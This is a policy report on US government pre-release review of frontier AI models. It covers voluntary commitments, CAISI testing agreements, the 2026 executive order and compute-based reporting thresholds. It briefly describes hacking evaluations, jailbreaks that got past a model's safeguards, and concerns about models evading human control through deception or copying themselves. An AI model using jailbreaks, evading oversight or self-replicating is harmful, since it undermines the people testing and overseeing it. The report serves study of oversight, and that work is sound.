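# Executive-branch review of frontier AI models before release in the United States

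## How frontier models are released and where a government review can step in

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the same definition. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category when better ones arrive. In the United States, the companies that train such models are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

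Pre-release review is any process in which a government sees or tests a model before its developer releases it. From 2023 to 2026, the Biden and Trump administrations tried several versions of it, all without a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose. As of June 2025, no federal law gave any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. The executive branch's options without Congress therefore depend a good deal on how models are released and which agencies already have powers over part of that process.

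### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of data (pretraining), then trains it further to behave as an assistant with certain values and limits (post-training). Engineers save copies of the model at successive stages, called snapshots, and may keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, for testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability set off the events of 2026, describes in unusual detail what comes next. Early signs in training worried the company, so it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff got the model on February 24. Anthropic's own teams and outside groups, including government organizations, tested it. On April 7 the company announced the model and said that only a limited set of partners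 would get it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

Six weeks passed between internal use and the announcement. A company can use a model on its own systems well before releasing it, and a review that starts at release misses that period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should look at internal use because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Anthropic alone decided to hold Mythos Preview back, and the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for managing catastrophic risk.

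General release came on June 9, when Anthropic put out one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that send certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained. Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company has kept this arrangement, and security teams and life scientists now apply for the less restricted version through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A government that wants to review "the model" has to decide whether to review the underlying system or the filtered product, because the two can differ greatly in what they let a user do.

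All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can filter and record them, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once this happens. An order to withdraw a hosted model can take effect the same day, but no order to the developer can recover weights that others have already copied. Nearly everything a review can accomplish for an open-weight model must therefore happen before the weights are published.

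### What an evaluation involves

A pre-release evaluation tests what a model can do before people outside the company can use it. The Trump administration's 2026 order singles out one ability, hacking.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports results on two kinds of task. The first was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated corporate network on which a full takeover requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best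 model.

The 3-in-10 success rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and performance was still improving at the cap. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later snapshot of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared a second network, which the earlier snapshot had failed to do. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. An official who wants to set a legal threshold at "can take over a company network unaided" has to specify the token limit, the snapshot and the defenses, and then revise the threshold when the test becomes too easy for newer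 models.

Better results need better access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of it:

- With black-box access testers can put questions to the model and read its answers.
- With grey-box access they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can retrain it on data of their own.
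- With white-box access they can inspect and alter its internal states in full.

Even at the shallowest level of access, it matters which version of the model testers get. If a model with its safeguards on declines to write an attack, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is unwilling or unable. Developers therefore frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms. Deeper access catches abilities that questioning alone misses, but it also carries risks. A tester who sees the model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and a leak of the test results could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries can probably contain these risks. Even so, companies have so far granted limited access. According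 to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

Time for testing is also scarce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 got one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that a week is enough for testers to run their existing tools and find obvious problems, but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The American order of June 2026 provides for "up to 30 days" of government access. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the American maximum is roughly the European minimum. Besides adding delay, a longer window gives the developer more time to change the model,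 so testers may end up with results for a version that nobody releases.

A government can also test models using intelligence agencies' secret knowledge about adversaries' methods and about weaknesses in sensitive systems, which private testers could not build into their own tests. The US agreements with developers therefore allow for testing in classified settings. The drawback is that a company's model may fail a test that the company is not allowed to see.

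### A ladder of oversight

Proposals for government review differ mostly in how much control they take from the developer. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Form of oversight | What a company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reporting | Tell the government about a model and about its own test results | The Biden order of 2023 |
| Access for testing | Let government testers use the model for a set time | The testing agreements with the Commerce Department |
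| A say over early access | Settle with officials which customers get the model first | OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| Approval before release | Wait for permission | A licensing law, which Congress has not passed |
| Recall after release | Withdraw or restrict a model already in use | The export-control order against Anthropic |

The most important political distinction is between testing models and approving them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that in May 2026 some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them. Other options under consideration included a formal government review.

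Review schemes differ both in how much they demand and in whether a company may decline. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would force developers above a set level of computing power to submit models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Approval can also be legally voluntary, but companies may wait for it anyway because they fear what happens to those that don't. Critics call this de facto licensing. Recall can follow set rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model, alongside mandatory testing before release.

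### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, typically to the officials who work for him. It can set them deadlines, tell them to consult one another and decide which of them takes the lead. It can bind anyone else only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power to do so (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). In domestic matters, that power nearly always comes from a statute. For example, when Trump ordered steps to keep meat and poultry plants running in April 2020, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. Without such authority, the courts can stop a president, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it blocked Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

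Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a later president could revoke Trump's.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days and disclaims any licensing requirement. The order invokes no statute, and without one the administration could not lawfully have made the review mandatory, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which the Institute for Law and AI published during the Biden administration, similarly concluded that a comprehensive licensing program would probably need substantial new legislation.

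Although the order is voluntary, ignoring it may still be risky for a company. The order leaves intact each agency's existing legal authority, which for some agencies is extensive. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to take two Anthropic models offline.

### The agencies

- **The Commerce Department** promotes and regulates American business. It houses both the government's main AI testers and its export-control office.
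- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models by agreement with their developers. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), went by the name US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.
- **BIS**, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs export controls on civilian technology and can require a company to get a license before it exports something.
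- **The NSA**, the National Security Agency, is the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the defense department. Under the 2026 order its director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
- **The Treasury** is the finance ministry. The order puts it in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and makes it one of three departments that design the review framework.
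- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, and it helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like to protect themselves.
- **The White House offices** coordinate the rest. Those that recur are the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the national security adviser and the Office of Management and Budget.

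The order does not name CAISI, which has the longest record of testing frontier models of any body on the list. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the framework, while Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

The date of the first testing agreements comes from MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the dates of most events in the summer of 2026 come from the Center for American Progress. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

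| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the Biden White House |
| October 2023 | Biden signs an AI order with a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden order |
| Autumn 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their bill for mandatory testing |
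| March 2026 | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
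| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's models return; GPT-5.6 gets a green light for broad release |
| Early August 2026 | The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework and does not publish it |
| Summer 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| December 2026 | The framework remains unpublished, and Congress has passed no law for binding review |

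## The 2023 voluntary commitments and the testing agreements with companies

The earliest attempt at pre-release review in the United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven companies had made commitments meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) reported. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024.

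### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, starting with testing. For every major release of a new model, company staff and independent experts would deliberately attack the model to find out what harm it can do, a practice called red-teaming. They would test whether the model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it can find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. They would also test whether it discriminates. The company would then publish an account of its safety tests, leaving out anything too dangerous to disclose.

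None of the outside experts had to come from the government. The companies did not promise to show officials a model before its release or to hold back a model that did badly.

The commitment on information sharing was weaker still. Companies would "work toward" telling one another and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only definite step was to set up or join a forum for this. The security commitments were more specific. Companies would store unreleased model weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who needed the weights for their jobs, and run a program to detect insider threats. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated images and audio, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and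 cancer.

In July, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Read literally, this let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any red-teaming. Most of the September signatories were well behind the frontier, so these commitments would have required almost nothing of them. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore applied to any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced.

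The commitments were non-binding, as JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* noted at the time, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them. The White House set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check compliance. It called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not affect the commitments, so they formally remain in place.

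### How well the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

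The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business better. If they are right, even a high score is weak evidence that the commitments changed what a company did.

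A low score is hard to interpret too. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish proof of compliance, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual scores it describes average 17%.) A company may have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

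The promises were also vague, which made them hard to score. Companies had promised to "protect children", for example, and Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The most informative indicator for pre-release review is the one on sharing non-public information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, both through testing agreements they signed a year after the commitments. Without those agreements, every company would have scored zero on this indicator.

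### Britain negotiates access first

Britain had already tried to give its government early access to models. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and got each to agree that British officials could test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how the two sides tried to work out what this meant.

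The British government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, since handing their most valuable property to one government would invite the same demand from others. British officials dropped the request after finding that they could do most of their planned testing through an ordinary chat interface. They also worried that company employees might watch the tests, because a developer that knows the questions could adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they asked about a harmless one that required the same skills.

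By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It seldom said whether a company had acted on its findings. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He also said the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks, so the institute could identify dangers in a model but not certify it as safe.

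### The American agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute, set up at NIST after Biden's AI order of October 2023, got similar access through separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would jointly research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

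The institute could suggest improvements but had no power to delay a launch. NIST's announcement omits most of the details needed to judge the agreements: how many days of access the testers would get, which version of a model they would test, what counted as a "major" model, and what would happen if a company and the institute disagreed about a result. Biden's order had separately required some developers to report their own test results, but the agreements did not depend on that requirement.

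### The first joint test

On October 22, 2024, less than eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) had both tested. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is among the fullest public accounts of a government's pre-release test.

The institutes described their access only as a "limited period" before release. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests and read the results by hand, looking for failures caused mainly by a confusing prompt or a broken tool rather than by the model. They fixed those problems, ran the full set and wrote up the findings. The trial stage takes scarce time, but without it testers can easily underrate a model, because users will have months to learn how to get the best out of it.

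In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. It received a description of a task and a list of software tools, and it replied with a command. The testers' system ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent the output back to the model, which replied with its next command. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the limit on steps.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the main scores. It compares the upgraded model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

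| Institute | Task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US | Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the American hacking challenges, the two models were one task apart, at 13 of 40 (32.5%) and 14 of 40 (35%). NIST warned that small gaps like this might fall within the margin of error.

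For biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model did clearly worse than human experts on everything except questions about reading tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A tester without time to set up the software would have missed this and reported that the model was below expert level. The British institute also ran biology tests but did not publish the results.

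The most worrying findings concerned Claude's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse), and these worked most of the time. British testers, who also used their own jailbreaks, routinely got around the safeguards. Other companies' models had the same weakness at the time.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, and the public got them on November 19, four weeks after the launch. The two institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested only a few areas, with limited time and money, on a pre-release version that might differ from later ones. Their caution was sensible, but it also meant that the test could not have served as an approval even if the law had required one. A regulator would have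 had to decide how many successful jailbreaks are too many, and the institutes had neither the job of deciding that nor an agreed standard for it.

A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December and covered biology, hacking and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The tests have since become harder, and the public no longer sees the results. The British institute's main hacking result in 2024 was that a model could solve about a third of apprentice-level tasks; by spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving most of the expert-level ones. Harder tests need far more computing time per attempt, and the 2024 testers warned that their limited computing time might lead them to understate what a model could do. The American agreements now allow classified testing, whereas the British testers had to use harmless stand-ins. Experts from other parts of the government also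 take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute's future looked doubtful when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. The administration restructured the institute and renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". But it kept the testing agreements and expanded them in the spring of 2026, after Mythos Preview had made officials anxious about AI-assisted hacking.

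On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, though NIST did not say which terms had changed. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

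The companies had their own reasons to sign. People at leading developers told Axios they saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" and wanted to get defensive hacking tools to the people who protect networks.

CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The agreements cover tests both before and after release, and CAISI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the evaluations came early enough to affect a launch.

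The announced agreements also seem least likely to cover open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. NIST's announcements name five developers, but not Meta, an original signatory of the 2023 commitments. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the participants as the leading developers of closed models, whose weights are not released.

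CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 officials dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman 2026) reported that unnamed officials said nobody had told them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in for him. According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc 2026), Fall's departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

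The institute has been short of money from the start. A 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to establish it, while its British counterpart had £100 million, about ten times as much. In January 2026 Congress approved $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST and up to $10 million to expand CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still judged CAISI underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. The sum also looks small compared with the computing cost of realistic hacking tests, which testers have to repeat many times to estimate how often a model succeeds.

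### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the *Journal* story, which relied on unnamed sources.

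The administration was divided. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, since it let the NSA decide which models count as "covered". The week before the story appeared, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Some of the pushback came from Trump's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". His main argument was about competition with China. CAISI had published research on security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Budd argued that American businesses could use such reports to avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to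 Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Around the same time, a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Neither effort had restored publication by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division that had stopped publishing its research. The article said CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

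Keeping some of this secret is defensible, because a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass a test if they had seen its questions. Tillipman, who opposes the new arrangement, accepts that the test material should stay confidential. The 2024 report on Claude shows that a government can publish useful findings without revealing such material. It described the kinds of tasks the model faced, how it compared with its rivals and the failure of its safeguards. Without such reports, customers and independent researchers have to rely on what the developer chooses to say about its own model, and Congress has little evidence for judging whether the testing is any good.

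### The case for the agreements and the case against

The main advantage of voluntary testing is that it has already taken place. The first joint test was finished within two months of the US agreements being announced. More than three years after the White House called the 2023 commitments a first step, Congress has yet to pass a law establishing binding review. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes, and NIST says the current ones leave room to respond quickly as AI advances.

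Expertise is another argument for the testing agreements. Testing a frontier model takes people who can build the software around it. Most agencies have nobody who can do this, but CAISI has had years of practice. In his letter, Budd called its team a trusted resource for the leading developers. Companies have given CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which is some evidence that he is right. A developer that expected a penalty for every bad result might offer only what the law required.

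That last point has some force, but the British experience suggests that the trust has a drawback. When the companies refused to give up their weights, the British government backed down, and officials privately concluded that they should not have asked. They may have been right that they did not need the weights in 2023, but a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid awkward requests, even when they become necessary. Goldman quotes Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit for machine-learning security, comparing the arrangement to foxes guarding a chicken house. McGraw was worried that only the companies can see and manage many of the security risks inside the models.

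The lack of sanctions is the most obvious weakness. A company breaks no law if it gives testers only two days, an outdated version of the model, or no access at all, or if it ignores what they find. The public does not know how much access each company promised, so outsiders could not tell if one fell short. Nothing NIST has announced would stop a developer from withdrawing altogether, which is most likely when a test threatens a valuable launch.

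The government can also withdraw or change the terms, and so far it has been less consistent than the companies. Since January 2025 the office has lost three directors, been given a new name and mission, renegotiated its agreements in private and stopped publishing. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have kept handing over their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she feared the administration wanted evaluations as a political tool to "own and wield". The office has little protection against that because it exists by executive decision and its staff report to the White House.

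Tillipman would keep the testing but have Congress give CAISI funding and a basis in law. CAISI would publish a common testing method and accredit outside assessors to apply it. The NSA would supply classified information about threats in a confidential annex instead of deciding which models are covered. Spreading the tests among several assessors would also reduce the risk of giving one institution early access to every powerful model, which would make it an attractive target for spies and industry influence. Her plan would fix the secrecy and some of the instability, but it would not by itself let anyone delay a release, so a developer could still launch a model over CAISI's objections.

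## The 2023 executive order's reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

The testing agreements were voluntary. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, contained the only binding federal duty on model developers. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies on matters as varied as civil rights and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Section 4.2 also applied to private companies, by directing the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training plans, security and test results. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which makes willful refusal to report a crime.

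The order required a developer to tell the government about a model, but not to get permission to train or release it.

### What companies had to report

The order, archived in AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

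A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and it still counted if safeguards kept users from its dangerous abilities. Releasing only a filtered product, as Anthropic later did with Claude Fable 5, would therefore not have exempted a developer from the duty.

Companies had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
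- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and digital security protected them.
- **Tests:** how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done about the results.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted related to biological weapons, hacking, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run such tests, so a company that had done little testing would have had few results to report.

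Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they developed models. Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. That directive rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

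### The thresholds

The definition of a dual-use foundation model is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows how well a model can hack until it exists. The order therefore used computing-power thresholds as a proxy and let Commerce revise them. BIS, Commerce's export-control office, proposed its own thresholds in the Federal Register (2024).

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
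|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same figure, counted per training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | More than 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no one-site condition |

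An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The cluster threshold follows from the model threshold, because it covered machines that could train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of that speed the run would take about 29 days.

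The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences tend to be much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. The order's definition required tens of billions of parameters, more than many biological models have, but the interim threshold applied to "any model" above 10^23 operations. It was therefore unclear from the text whether the developer of a biological model with 7 billion parameters had to report it.

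### Working out which models were covered

Outsiders can estimate the computing behind a model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in the training data. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

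| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 405 billion | 42 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes, barely |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The first row matches Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Training it took a little over a third of the computing that would have triggered a report. Meta would have had to train it on about 2.7 times as much text to exceed the reporting threshold.

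Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on its design and on how the company counts operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model in the table used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, about one-seventeenth of the threshold. Chips also often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. A company that counted each combined step as one operation would get 6 × 10^25 for the trillion-parameter model as listed in the table, which is below the threshold. The BIS proposal ruled this out by counting the combined step as two operations.

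### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A company can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model is at least partly finished. Officials can also compare the compute figure with the chips the company owns. Small developers fall below the threshold because they cannot afford that much computing. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

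It also reported that the minimum compute threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use" in September 2024. So for most of the time the reporting duty was in force, it applied to models that companies were planning or building, and the government learned little from it about those already on the market.

The main weakness of a threshold based on training is that computing power is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, for example by training a small model on the output of a large one. Ability also depends on how much computing power a model uses when it runs, which the threshold does not count. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did better in the British hacking tests when it could use more.

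The BIS proposal also left a gap for retraining because it counted operations in each training run. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it to write attack software would use a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so that run would not have to be reported. The proposal also covered only American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, plus people located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would have had no duty to report, even if Americans could download the result.

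Commerce could update the thresholds, but it was not obvious whether it should raise or lower them. BIS expected that updates might limit the number of additional companies affected as AI spread, which suggests raising the thresholds as the frontier advanced. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the government would have to lower the thresholds to keep tracking the same level of risk.

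These errors are tolerable for a reporting duty. A company whose large model proves harmless loses some staff time to paperwork. Under a licensing law, the same error could delay a harmless product for months, so a threshold that is good enough for reporting may not be good enough for licensing. The Biden administration nevertheless used a compute threshold again in its January 2025 export rule on model weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

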